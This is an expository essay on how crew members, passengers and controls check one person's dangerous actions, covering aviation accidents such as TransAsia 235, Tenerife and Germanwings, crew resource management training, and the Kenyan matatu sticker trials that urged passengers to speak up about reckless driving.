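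This happened on TransAsia Airways flight 235, an ATR 72 turboprop that took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015. According to the *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016) by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, an intermittent electrical fault, probably in poor solder joints, may have set off an automatic system designed for engine failures. The system increased the power of engine 1, which was working, and feathered the propeller of engine 2, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that they gave no thrust. The display showed the procedure for a failure of engine 2, but the pilot flying pulled back the power lever for engine 1.

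The table counts seconds from the master warning. The lever angles are those on the flight recorder.

| Seconds | Engine 1, the working engine | The monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pilot flying announces that he will pull it back; the lever moves from 75 to 66 degrees | Tells him to wait and cross-check |
| 22 | No further reduction yet | Begins the engine failure check |
| 27 | The pilot flying announces it again; the lever moves to 49 degrees | Warns about the speed, then confirms that engine 2 has failed |
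| 35–37 | The lever reaches idle | Tells him to wait and mentions the throttle |
| 46 | The fuel is off | Has just repeated part of the shutdown call without an engine number |
| 87 | No thrust | Realises that both sides have lost power |
| 102 | The crew moves the fuel control out of the off position | The attempted restart comes too late |

Seven seconds after that last step, the pilot flying said he had pulled back the wrong throttle. The aircraft stalled, struck a taxi on an overpass and crashed into the Keelung River. Forty-three of the 58 people on board died.

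The action was easy to observe. The levers stood between the two pilots, and the pilot flying named engine 1 aloud three times, though not as its lever went to idle. The monitoring pilot, who was also a captain and had more flying hours, first objected within seconds of the lever starting to move. The lever was already moving by then, but the fuel stayed on for another 41 seconds, during which either pilot could have restored full power by pushing the lever forward.

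The crew missed several checks, some of them before the emergency. They omitted the pre-take-off briefing meant to prepare them for an engine failure. During the take-off run, the monitoring pilot reported that the automatic system was not armed. They should have stopped, although the airline had no clear written policy requiring it. They agreed to continue, and the system armed a few seconds later. When the warning came, they did not complete the procedure for identifying the failed engine before touching a lever. The Aviation Safety Council found that the two captains failed to get information from each other about the state of the engines, and that the pilot flying did not respond properly to what his colleague told him.

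At 27 seconds, the monitoring pilot confirmed the failure of engine 2 while his colleague was reducing engine 1, and the answer was "okay". Both callouts were audible and sounded correct, but they contradicted each other and nobody noticed. The aviation site Code7700, in *Case Study TransAsia GE235*, takes this as a sign that the monitoring pilot didn't notice which lever was moving. That fits what he said at that moment, though he had objected to the first announcement and soon mentioned the throttle again. He may instead have seen the lever move without understanding which engine it affected, or understood and then lost track while he watched the speed. The recording doesn't show which of these happened.

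Workload made either mistake more likely. The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the warning, and the Council found that this reduced his capacity to assess the emergency. The falling speed should have exposed the error while it was still reversible, but it also added to the workload of a crew already close to a stall. A third pilot with more than 16,000 flying hours was watching from the jump seat, but he had only eight hours on this version of the aircraft. He remarked that they were low and later asked how it had come to this. The pilot flying was the first person on the recording to say that the wrong engine was off.

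TransAsia 235 is also relevant to the argument about sticks, because an ATR 72 has linked control columns. The pilot flying made inappropriate inputs as the aircraft slowed. The stall warning system shook both columns, but the crew did not respond in time. The monitoring pilot could feel the other pilot's inputs through his own column, unlike his counterpart on Air France 447, but that did not give him a correct understanding of the state of the engines.

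### Air India 171

An Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. A preliminary report published a month later by India's accident investigators found that the engines' two fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other (DW, 2025). The switches returned to "run" 10 to 14 seconds later, according to the Financial Times' *Fuel to Air India 171's engines was cut off*, but the engines had already lost thrust.

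In the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. According to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), the report did not identify which pilot said what, establish why the switches had moved, or assign blame.

In July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the fuel control switch's locking mechanism. *Air India Crash* (2026) adds that the manufacturer's facility in Seattle was still examining the complete thrust control module. A pilots' federation has asked investigators to look at a serious electrical failure and fire on the same aircraft in 2022, but doesn't claim a causal link. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that the inquiry is nearly complete but the final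 report has no publication date.

The timing matters whatever the cause turns out to be. On TransAsia 235, the pilots had 41 seconds between the first announcement and the loss of fuel. On Air India 171, the two switches moved about a second apart, which is too little time for anyone to notice a movement, name the engine and get an answer. The question on the recording is a challenge, but it came after the fuel was off. The crew could then only reverse the action, and an engine that has lost its fuel just after take-off may need more time to recover than a low aircraft has.

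The lock on a fuel switch guards against a careless knock by making a pilot lift the switch before moving it, but it doesn't require a second person. Designers could make the monitoring pilot's approval physically necessary, for instance with a control that she has to hold down before the other pilot can cut the fuel. That would stop one pilot from shutting down an engine alone by mistake. But it would also stop a pilot from shutting down a burning engine while the other was unconscious, and it would not help if an electrical fault cut the fuel without anyone touching the switch.

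## Speaking up: when crew and passengers challenge

The monitoring pilot on TransAsia 235 told his colleague to wait, but his colleague still pulled the power lever back to idle. A spoken challenge cannot physically stop an action. It can work only if someone notices the problem, decides to speak and describes the danger, and the person acting hears and heeds the warning.

For a checker who can only speak, d (the share of rash actions stopped) is the product of the success rates at these five stages. If each stage works in 90% of the cases that reach it, d is about 59%. If people who notice a problem mention it only half the time, d drops to about 33%, and it could not exceed 50% even with perfect wording and listening. Trying again can help if the first attempt went unheard, but not if nobody noticed the problem.

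### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, collided on the runway of Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people, the most in any aviation accident. Both had diverted there after a bomb exploded at the airport on Gran Canaria. The KLM aircraft stood at one end of the runway, ready to take off, while the Pan Am aircraft taxied towards it through fog. The KLM captain was one of the airline's most prominent pilots, and he had recently examined his first officer on the 747. A flight engineer sat behind them.

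The first challenge worked. As the captain began to open the throttles, the first officer told him that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain held the aircraft and told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The first officer was still reading the route back when the captain released the brakes.

The fog hid the Pan Am aircraft, so the KLM crew could learn only from the radio that it was still on the runway. The flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were off the runway, but the two pilots, busy with the take-off, gave no sign of having noticed.

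The first officer had objected half a minute earlier, but he did not object again when the aircraft started to roll. He may have believed they now had permission, or been reluctant to correct the captain twice. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such a large mistake. Under an authority gradient, people can therefore stay silent because they trust their superior as well as because they fear him.

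The first officer told the controller that they were "now at take-off" instead of objecting, and the controller apparently took this to mean that they were in position and waiting. The engineer's wording was also weak, because he asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was not clear of the runway, and a question can be settled without the action that a call to stop demands. But the engineer had only a suspicion, which a question expressed accurately.

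The controller told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off, and at almost the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The transmissions interfered with each other, and a shrill tone covered much of both warnings in the KLM cockpit.

The captain asked the engineer to repeat the question, then answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the engineer nor the first officer pressed the point. About eight seconds later, the first officer called out the speed beyond which a crew normally can't abandon a take-off, and the collision came about five seconds after that. The captain could still have braked when the engineer spoke, though the aircraft might not have stopped in time.

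The Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower than on the captain's conduct. In their view, clearer radio language would have helped more than colleagues who were more willing to challenge him. Controllers later restricted the word "take-off" to giving or cancelling permission for it. But the engineer had noticed the danger despite the confusion, and his question did not stop the captain.

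### What accident records leave out

The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, it found that crew members failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns flying.

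If captains and first officers share the flying equally, accidents were at least four times as common when the captain was flying. An authority gradient would produce this pattern, because a captain can correct a first officer more easily than a first officer can correct a captain. But captains may also choose to fly in bad weather or at difficult airports, which would raise their share of the accidents even if both ranks challenged each other equally well.

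The figure of 31 out of 37 doesn't show how often challenges fail, because it comes only from accidents, and a successful challenge prevents the accident. Suppose that pilots make 1,000 errors, each of which will cause an accident unless a colleague steps in. There will be 10 accidents if colleagues stop 99% of the errors, and 500 if they stop half. In both cases, investigators who study only the accidents will find no successful challenges.

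Estimating how often challenges succeed requires data from flights that end safely. In a NASA study of checklists and monitoring by Dismukes and Berman (2010), observers of 60 airline flights counted about 900 departures from procedure, most of them minor. The crews caught fewer than one in five. Captains were more than twice as likely to catch a first officer's deviation as first officers were to catch a captain's. This is better evidence of an authority gradient than the accident figures, though captains also have more experience and may notice more. Some of the silence was probably harmless, since a pilot who mentioned every trivial slip would soon be ignored.

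### Silence and soft words

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked more than 1,700 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they had a safety concern. They said they had spoken up only about half the time. Their reasons for silence included fear of damaging a working relationship, fear of punishment and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing. Captains, who had little to fear from their juniors, sometimes kept quiet to preserve a good atmosphere.

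These are recollections, and nobody checked how serious the concerns were or whether a colleague was already dealing with them. But if the figure is even roughly right, crew members stay silent too often for most cockpit equipment to compensate. A linked control column, for example, helps a first officer notice the captain's input, but she may still say nothing.

When crew members do speak up, rank affects how directly they do it. For *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave pilots descriptions of hazardous situations and asked what they would say to a colleague. With a storm ahead, a captain would typically tell the first officer to turn, while a first officer was more likely to hint, for instance by remarking that the weather on the radar looked bad. The captain then has to work out that the first officer wants to change course.

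When Fischer and Orasanu had pilots judge different wordings, both captains and first officers tended to prefer requests that explained the problem or appealed to what the crew as a whole needed to do over bare commands and hints. A first officer who says "we need to turn right now to stay clear of that storm" proposes an action and gives a reason without claiming the captain's authority. The study measured what pilots said they would say and what they thought would work, which may differ from what happens in a busy cockpit.

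### Teaching crews to object

In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not make the urgency clear to him. NASA held a workshop on the problem the following year, and United began training its crews in 1981. Airlines now call this training crew resource management (CRM). It teaches crews to share information, divide tasks and question each other, and captains to invite questions.

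Graded assertiveness is one of its techniques. A crew member starts mildly and becomes more forceful if the danger persists. On an approach flown too slowly, the steps might be:

1. Ask the pilot flying whether he has seen that the speed is low.
2. Tell him what will happen if it keeps falling.
3. Address him directly and say what he should do, such as adding power or abandoning the approach.
4. Warn him that the danger is immediate and prepare to take control.

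The mild start makes it easier to speak up, because a mistaken question does little harm. But the ladder takes time. At five seconds a step, it would have taken 20 seconds, and the KLM aircraft hit the other about 17 seconds after the engineer's first question. Crew members therefore have to be ready to start with the most forceful step.

Under the two-challenge rule, a monitoring pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges treats the pilot flying as incapacitated and takes the controls. Both pilots agree to the rule beforehand, so the monitoring pilot follows a procedure instead of making a personal judgment about a superior. But the rule depends on what the crew counts as an adequate response. The KLM captain answered the engineer with confidence, and the pilot flying Air France 447 agreed to descend and lowered the nose a little. A crew that accepted any reply as adequate would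 not have applied the rule in either case.

Reviews of CRM research find changes in behaviour as well as in attitudes. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) examined 58 evaluations and found that trainees generally liked the courses, their attitudes improved, and many behaved differently in simulators or under observation. A meta-analysis by O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller effect on knowledge. Neither review found enough evidence to settle whether the training makes airlines safer.

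The behavioural evidence is weaker for challenges in particular, because trainees who know that an instructor is assessing their assertiveness have a reason to speak up that they lack on an ordinary flight. Accidents are too rare to measure the effect of a single airline's course, and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

### Passengers as checkers

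Kenyan minibuses, known as matatus, crash often enough for researchers to measure how speaking up affects accidents. Professional rank is also not a factor, since the people who might object are passengers. James Habyarimana and William Jack, economists at Georgetown University, ran two large trials in which stickers inside the vehicles urged passengers to protest against dangerous driving.

Matatu drivers have an incentive to hurry because they gain from collecting extra fares. Owners can't watch them drive, and police stops may yield a bribe rather than a fine. *State versus Consumer Regulation* (Habyarimana and Jack, 2016) examined rules introduced in 2004 that required speed governors and seat belts. Accidents seemed to fall at first, but many vehicles were off the road for refitting, and a month later the rules had no discernible effect on insurance claims. Some drivers had installed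 devices that let them turn the governor off while driving, though passengers would be present when they did.

Passengers may still keep quiet, each hoping somebody else will speak. In *Heckle and Chide*, Habyarimana and Jack (2009) modelled this as a game between two passengers. Everyone benefits if the driver slows down, but only those who speak risk consequences such as embarrassment or an angry reply. In an invented example, suppose safer driving is worth 3 to each passenger if one of them speaks and 8 if both do.

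| Cost of speaking | Each passenger's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Stay silent, whatever the other does | Both stay silent, though both would gain if both spoke |
| 4 | Speak only if the other does | Both speak or both stay silent |
| 2 | Speak, whatever the other does | Both speak |

A sticker can reduce the burden of complaining by making complaints seem legitimate. In the middle case, it can also help without changing that burden, by leading each passenger to expect the other's support.

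### The first trial

A small pilot in 2007 failed because the stickers quickly disappeared from the vehicles. For the full trial in 2008, Habyarimana and Jack recruited 2,276 long-distance matatus. Vehicles with odd-numbered licence plates were to get five stickers and those with even-numbered plates none. Some stickers carried only text, in English and Kiswahili, while others showed gruesome injuries. Field staff put them above the passenger windows, where everyone in the main cabin could see at least one but the driver couldn't see them directly.

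To keep the stickers in place, the researchers ran a weekly lottery for drivers in the sticker group. The top prize was about $60, roughly a week's wages, and a winner was paid only if an inspector found all five stickers intact. Four insurance companies supplied the claims records and did not know about the experiment while it was running.

Before the trial, about 6.5% of the vehicles a year had a claim. Afterwards, the rate rose by about 3.2 percentage points in the group without stickers and hardly changed in the sticker group. The reported fall of half to two-thirds is therefore from the rate of about 10% that Habyarimana and Jack expected without stickers. This estimate assumes that claims in both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount. They tested the method on the previous year, when there were no stickers, and found no significant difference in trend.

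Some drivers refused the stickers, and some vehicles in the other group got them. Claims fell by 44% when the groups were compared as originally assigned, and by 65% after adjusting for vehicles that did not follow their assignment. Claims involving an injury or death fell by about half on the first method. The 44% estimate amounts to some 50 fewer claims a year among about 1,150 vehicles, a large effect based on a modest number of events.

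The benefit seemed to fade as the stickers disappeared. In a sample of 284 vehicles, the share with all five stickers fell from 44% at recruitment to 18% eight months later. The difference in claims between the groups shrank by a similar proportion over three quarters, although none of the quarterly differences was statistically significant on its own.

### Was heckling the cause?

Habyarimana and Jack surveyed drivers and passengers eight months into the trial. Among drivers whose vehicles had never had stickers, 5.6% said passengers had heckled them in the past week. The share was about 10 percentage points higher among drivers whose vehicles still had stickers.

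On trips that at least one passenger rated as dangerous, 36% of passengers reported heckling in vehicles without stickers and 54% in vehicles that still had them. There was no such increase on safer trips, where 50% reported it without stickers and 47% with them. In terms of the earlier formula, the stickers seem to have prompted more justified objections without adding false ones.

However, the survey supports the heckling explanation only weakly. Drivers of vehicles without stickers reported heckling on only 3.8% of their most recent trips, yet half of the passengers in such vehicles reported it on trips they considered safe. The passengers' question also covered remarks to the conductor, but that hardly explains the gap. Passengers in vehicles without stickers also reported less heckling on dangerous trips than on safe ones. Either heckling made some trips safer, or the two groups understood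 the questions differently.

Heckling could have caused the improvement even if it did not become more common, because a driver who expects passengers to shout at him may slow down before they do. If so, passengers should have felt safer in vehicles with stickers. But they were about 4 percentage points less likely to call the trip safe, though the estimate is imprecise and the pictures of severed limbs on stickers may have made them more nervous.

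The stickers may also have influenced drivers directly. They were out of the driver's direct view, but he had agreed to carry them, heard what they were for and had to keep them intact to win a prize. One message in the later campaign was "Don't let a reckless driver get away with murder", which a driver could take personally even if no passenger spoke up.

The lottery is another possible cause, because only the sticker group could enter it. It rewarded drivers for keeping stickers, not for driving well, but a driver expecting an inspection might have been more careful. *Safer Driving for a Price*, a later trial with 203 Kenyan minibuses, reports that incentives linked to safety reduced speeding by 29%, though the effect faded quickly. Those incentives targeted the driving itself, so the result is weak evidence of how much a prize for keeping stickers would affect driving.

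### The second trial

A larger trial from 2011 to 2013 addressed some of these doubts. J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya* reports a sample of 11,737 vehicles, recruited when somebody bought insurance for them. A computer assigned each vehicle at random. About 8,000 received one of four kinds of protest sticker, with text alone or with pictures of passengers objecting, injuries or crashes. Another 1,759 got placebo stickers that read "Travel Well", and their drivers could also enter the lottery. The remaining 2,093 had neither stickers nor a lottery.

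| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,276 | 11,737 |
| Placebo stickers | No | Yes |
| Expected claims a year without protest stickers | About 10% | 6.86% |
| Estimated fall in claims | 44% to 65% | 25% on average |
| Effect on passenger complaints | More on dangerous trips | No significant difference |

Half of the protest stickers added a Kiswahili proverb meaning roughly "unity is strength". J-PAL reports that these lowered claims by 32%, more than the average, which fits the idea that passengers need to expect support from one another. But *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018), a review of both trials by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that the researchers did not test whether the differences between kinds of sticker were statistically significant.

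According to J-PAL, the researchers could not rule out that the placebo group's neutral stickers also had an effect, so some of the improvement may have come from the lottery or from taking part. Even a clear advantage over the placebo would not have shown whether the protest messages influenced passengers or drivers. A trial that put the same messages on the dashboard, where only the driver could read them, would help separate the two effects.

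The interviews with 9,807 passengers don't show that the stickers led more people to speak up. Passengers reported reckless driving on 15% of trips. About 17% of all passengers complained to the driver, and some 30% of those complaints were about reckless driving, so about 5% of passengers complained about it. If all of these passengers were among those who reported reckless driving, about one in three who reported it had objected. J-PAL notes that the effect on complaints is hard to measure, because stickers that make drivers more careful also leave passengers with less to complain about.

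Average moving speed fell by only about 1 km/h, and GiveWell doubts that this can explain a 25% fall in claims. A small change in the average could hide a large change in a few dangerous moments, such as when passengers shout and the driver abandons overtaking, but the trial did not record such moments.

GiveWell's most important objection is that the vehicles that later got protest stickers had a higher accident rate than the others before the trial. If that was bad luck, their rate would have tended to fall towards the average without any stickers, and the fall would have looked like a benefit of the stickers. Habyarimana and Jack replied that these vehicles had also been riskier in earlier years, which suggests a lasting difference. In that case, they argued, the trial probably understates the benefit. Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the vehicles' accident record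 had also got worse just before the trial, and that part of the difference could still have been temporary.

Habyarimana and Jack (2014) registered *Zusha! A randomized behavior change road safety intervention* only after the trial had ended, so the registration can't show which comparisons they had planned. The registration lists insurance claims and vehicle speeds as the main outcomes, and an 80% chance of detecting 50% fewer accidents in the main message groups than in the comparison group. A trial of that size is poorly suited to ranking stickers whose effects differ by a few percentage points.

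Together, the two trials make it likely that the stickers reduced accidents, though probably by less than the first trial suggested. GiveWell also considered the evidence reasonably strong but heavily discounted the published effects. The evidence that passengers caused the reduction by speaking up is much weaker.

### Looking for the effect elsewhere

Georgetown planned further trials in three other East African countries, but the one in Rwanda was delayed indefinitely, according to GiveWell (2017). The *Tanzania Study Protocol* covered 3,598 large and medium-sized buses, but such buses had only about 300 recorded accidents a year nationwide. The police would not let the researchers see the accident records directly and instead filled in a special form. GiveWell suspected that station officers left out minor accidents, which would make an effect harder to detect.

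The Ugandan trial had about three times the statistical power of the Tanzanian one. By 2018, GiveWell had taken preliminary results from both countries into account in its estimates but was still waiting for the final ones. The Life You Can Save's *Our Decision to No Longer Feature Zusha! On Our Best Charities List* later credited the two trials with "valuable insight" without giving a result for accidents. It also describes a trial with a Nigerian bus company that began in November 2022 with nearly 3,000 vehicles. No estimate of the effect on accidents appears to have been published for any of these three countries, so the case still rests on the Kenyan evidence and the same two researchers.

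A single round of stickers also does not seem to create a lasting habit. Habyarimana and Jack told GiveWell that they had found no long-term effect seven years after the first trial. They concluded that passengers need continual encouragement, and the Kenyan campaign began changing its sticker designs every six months. Segawa's *Stickers Urge Ugandan Passengers to Call out Reckless Drivers* quotes a woman who travels 400 miles by bus to her home village and advises passengers to stay calm and pray silently.

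Zambia's road safety agency first used stickers that let passengers report a driver without confronting them. A passenger could call a free number to reach the agency, which would call the vehicle's owner, who would then call the driver. In *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers*, Phiri, Prescott and colleagues (2018) note that the owner might not answer and that passengers remained in danger while the message was passed on. They set out a trial of new stickers that urged passengers to speak to the driver directly, with sticker checks by enforcement officers replacing a lottery. A prize could then not explain any improvement, but drivers might also behave better because officers were inspecting their vehicles.

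## Taking the controls from a pilot or an autopilot

If a pilot ignores every challenge, the other pilot's only option is to take the controls, which must be within reach and working. The crew also needs a rule about whose input counts when both pilots act at once. They need an agreed trigger for taking over as well, so that nobody has to decide in the last few seconds whether to do it.

When two pilots fight over linked control columns, the one who applies more force usually prevails. BEA's (2016) report on the Germanwings crash lists earlier cases in which one pilot tried to overpower another. In 1982, the captain of a Japan Airlines DC-8, who had schizophrenia, pushed the column forward just before landing, 164 feet up. The co-pilot pulled, but he couldn't raise the nose because the captain was pushing with both hands, and 24 people died. In 1999, the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767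 returned to the cockpit to find the aircraft diving and asked the relief co-pilot to "pull with me". The co-pilot kept commanding the nose down, for reasons that investigators could not determine, and 217 people died.

Airbus sidesticks each have a red button that lets one pilot take control from the other. While a pilot holds down her button, the other stick has no effect, and after about 40 seconds it stays off even if she lets go. A recorded voice announces which side has priority, and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost it. The last pilot to press gets priority, so the other pilot can take it back by pressing his own button, as happened briefly on Air France 447. The button works well when both pilots move their sticks at once by accident, but it can't settle a dispute in which both insist on having control.

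In normal flight, pilots hand over control aloud. One says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control", and many operators add a third call to confirm it. An anecdote on Code7700 (2020) describes what can happen without these calls. An instructor and a student in a T-38, a training jet with one seat behind the other, felt the stick resist them, concluded that the controls had failed, and ejected. From his parachute, the student saw the empty aircraft flying on with its wings level. The pilots had probably been pushing against each other without realizing it, since neither could see the other's hand.

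A junior pilot may lack the words for taking control from a senior one. When a captain says "I've got it", the co-pilot lets go, but Besco (1990), a retired airline captain and psychologist, pointed out in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* that co-pilots had no equivalent phrase that everyone accepted. He wanted one as unmistakable as a fighter pilot's call to a leader to "break hard right", which the leader obeys without discussion. The flight manual of his former airline, American, made first officers responsible for warning the captain however often he ignored them. It also gave the captain the privilege of ignoring them, so it protected their right to challenge him but did not let them override him.

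### When the captain stops responding

Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) tested whether first officers at United Airlines would take over from a captain who was no longer fit to fly. On simulated approaches in poor weather and visibility, each captain feigned subtle incapacitation at a set point, ceasing to fly properly but not visibly collapsing. Foushee's review of how aircrews work together, *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, reports that about a quarter of the flights "hit the ground" because the first officer did not take control.

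Foushee interprets the result as a sign that first officers were reluctant to question or replace captains. That may explain part of it, but some first officers may have noticed too late, because an incapacitated captain who sits upright with his hands near the controls looks much like one who is concentrating. The overall figure doesn't separate those who didn't notice from those who noticed and held back, and the two groups need different remedies.

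The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, describes remedies for both in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its medical manual. A series of 81 simulated incapacitations showed that pilots needed a way to detect subtle cases and a plan for handling them. The "two communication" rule deals with detection. A pilot should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to a single one if the aircraft is already deviating significantly from procedure or its flight path. The two-challenge rule turns a similar test into a trigger for taking over. The plan has three steps, in this order:

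1. Keep control of the aircraft.
2. Get the incapacitated pilot away from the controls and leave cabin crew to look after him.
3. Reorganise the cockpit and land.

In a later study, Chapman (1984), the medical director of a British airline, reported more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations staged during routine simulator checks. In about 800 of them nothing else went wrong, and only one in 400 of these ended in a simulated crash, a hundredth of the rate in the United study. Training probably explains some of the difference, but pilots on a check also expect something to happen. ICAO acknowledges this, so for its own calculations it assumes a higher rate of one fatal accident per 100 incapacitations during take-off, initial climb, approach and landing.

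On a one-hour flight these critical phases take up about a tenth of the time, and ICAO assumes that the second pilot always copes during the rest. The second pilot thus reduces the risk of a fatal accident by a factor of 10 × 100, or 1,000. Regulators can therefore license an airline pilot with about a 1% annual chance of incapacitation, or roughly one in a million per hour. If second pilots failed as often as in the United study, the factor would be only 10 × 4, or 40. Much of the value that regulators place on a second pilot depends on her willingness to take over.

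The detection rule also assumes that healthy captains answer. Foushee describes a commuter flight in 1979 whose captain, a vice-president of the airline, apparently became incapacitated on the approach. The first officer was newly hired and still on probation. According to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, he said he had made a series of callouts on the way down. But the captain was known for not acknowledging what colleagues told him, so his silence gave the first officer little reason for alarm. The first officer did not take control before the crash.

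ICAO considers the training less effective for mental incapacitation. The hardest case is a confused or obstinate captain who is still talking, and so passes the two-communication test, and who is physically able to resist a takeover.

### A locked door

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. Less than half a minute later, the co-pilot, now alone, changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily into the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

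The time available to intervene was unusually long. BEA puts the change of altitude at 9:30:53 and the impact at 9:41:06, more than ten minutes later. An air traffic controller noticed the descent within three minutes and called the aircraft, but got no answer. The captain requested entry to the cockpit at 9:34:31, when the aircraft was still above 25,000 feet and six and a half minutes from impact. He would have needed only seconds at the controls to stop the descent. Calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door had no effect.

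The door's designers had allowed for a pilot collapsing alone in the cockpit. Somebody outside can enter an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a pilot inside can in effect veto entry by moving a switch to "lock", which keeps the door shut and disables the keypad for five minutes. He can repeat this as often as he likes.

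That refusal is there to stop hijackers who have forced a crew member to reveal the code. BEA found that because the door was reinforced to meet security requirements, nobody could get in before the impact. The same barrier had helped three years earlier, in 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board, and passengers restrained the first captain after he tried to get back in. A locked door keeps out whichever pilot is outside, even if the dangerous one is at the controls.

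### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. Airlines in several countries, including the United States, already did this, usually by having a flight attendant come in when one pilot left.

A flight attendant in the cockpit can let a pilot back in, although she can't fly the aircraft herself. On the A320, a handle on the inside of the cockpit door unlocks it mechanically, whatever the position of the lock switch. On Germanwings 9525, an attendant could have opened the door as soon as the captain knocked, unless the co-pilot stopped her by force. Her presence might also have deterred him, since he had waited until he was alone. An attendant would have been less useful near the ground, as on the Japan Airlines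 DC-8, where a trained pilot was already at the other control column. A second pilot's presence also didn't save a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, when the captain deliberately flew it into the ground.

The recommendation was unpopular with pilots. EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) covers about 3,780 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, the agency also analysed a weighted group of 268 that included all the airlines, authorities and trade associations that replied. Of these 268, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did and 22 had no opinion. Respondents most often named a risk to security, followed by other safety risks, extra stress for cabin crew and distraction.

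In July 2016, EASA left it to each airline to assess the risk and decide whether to keep the two-in-the-cockpit practice. Australia's regulator did the same in 2018. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*, Australian airlines had found that the practice had little deterrent effect, complicated access to the cockpit and might lead to someone knocking a switch. They accepted that it could help if the remaining pilot fell ill, but thought the added risks outweighed this.

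Neither decision was based on a count of incidents. The survey collected opinions, and EASA warned that they might not be representative. In 2015, an EASA task force looked for incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and found none on record, even though many airlines had used the practice for years. A German task force that included airlines and authorities concluded that the rule increased safety, although the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing it.

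Lufthansa once required a crew member to stay with any pilot left alone in the cockpit but later changed that procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa captain left the cockpit of an Airbus A321 bound for Seville with 205 people on board. Within minutes the first officer had a seizure caused by an undiagnosed neurological condition, according to *Single Pilot Operations?*, an article by BAAI, Malta's air accident investigators.

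The captain came back after eight minutes. He entered the normal code, which only signals the pilot inside to open the door, and got no response. *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024* reports that he then entered the emergency code, and the first officer opened the door by hand before the countdown ended. The first officer had been alone for eleven minutes. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed safely. The lock was working as designed, since the door would have opened by itself a few seconds later. But the captain didn't know anything was wrong until he returned, and a flight attendant in the cockpit could have told him at once.

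EASA reinstated its recommendation in May 2026 with *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*. The bulletin gives incapacitation as the main reason and cites the Lufthansa case among others. Based on experience in countries that require the practice and at European airlines that kept it, EASA now judges that the practice has not introduced risks greater than that of a pilot locked out of the cockpit. The bulletin gives no figures for this. To address the earlier objections, it says the second person must be trained, must not sit in a pilot's seat, and must have defined duties such as operating the door and raising the alarm. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and a national authority can accept an alternative that the airline shows to be equally safe.

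### Automation that resists its pilots

In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had working controls within reach and were trying to keep the plane flying, but software kept moving part of the tail against their efforts. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

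The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, the software turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Each activation could last about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them.

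Boeing treated an unwanted activation as a case of runaway stabiliser, a fault that 737 pilots already trained for. During certification, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. They would pull back on the column and trim the other way, and if the movement continued, they would cut off electric power to the stabiliser with two switches on the centre console. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

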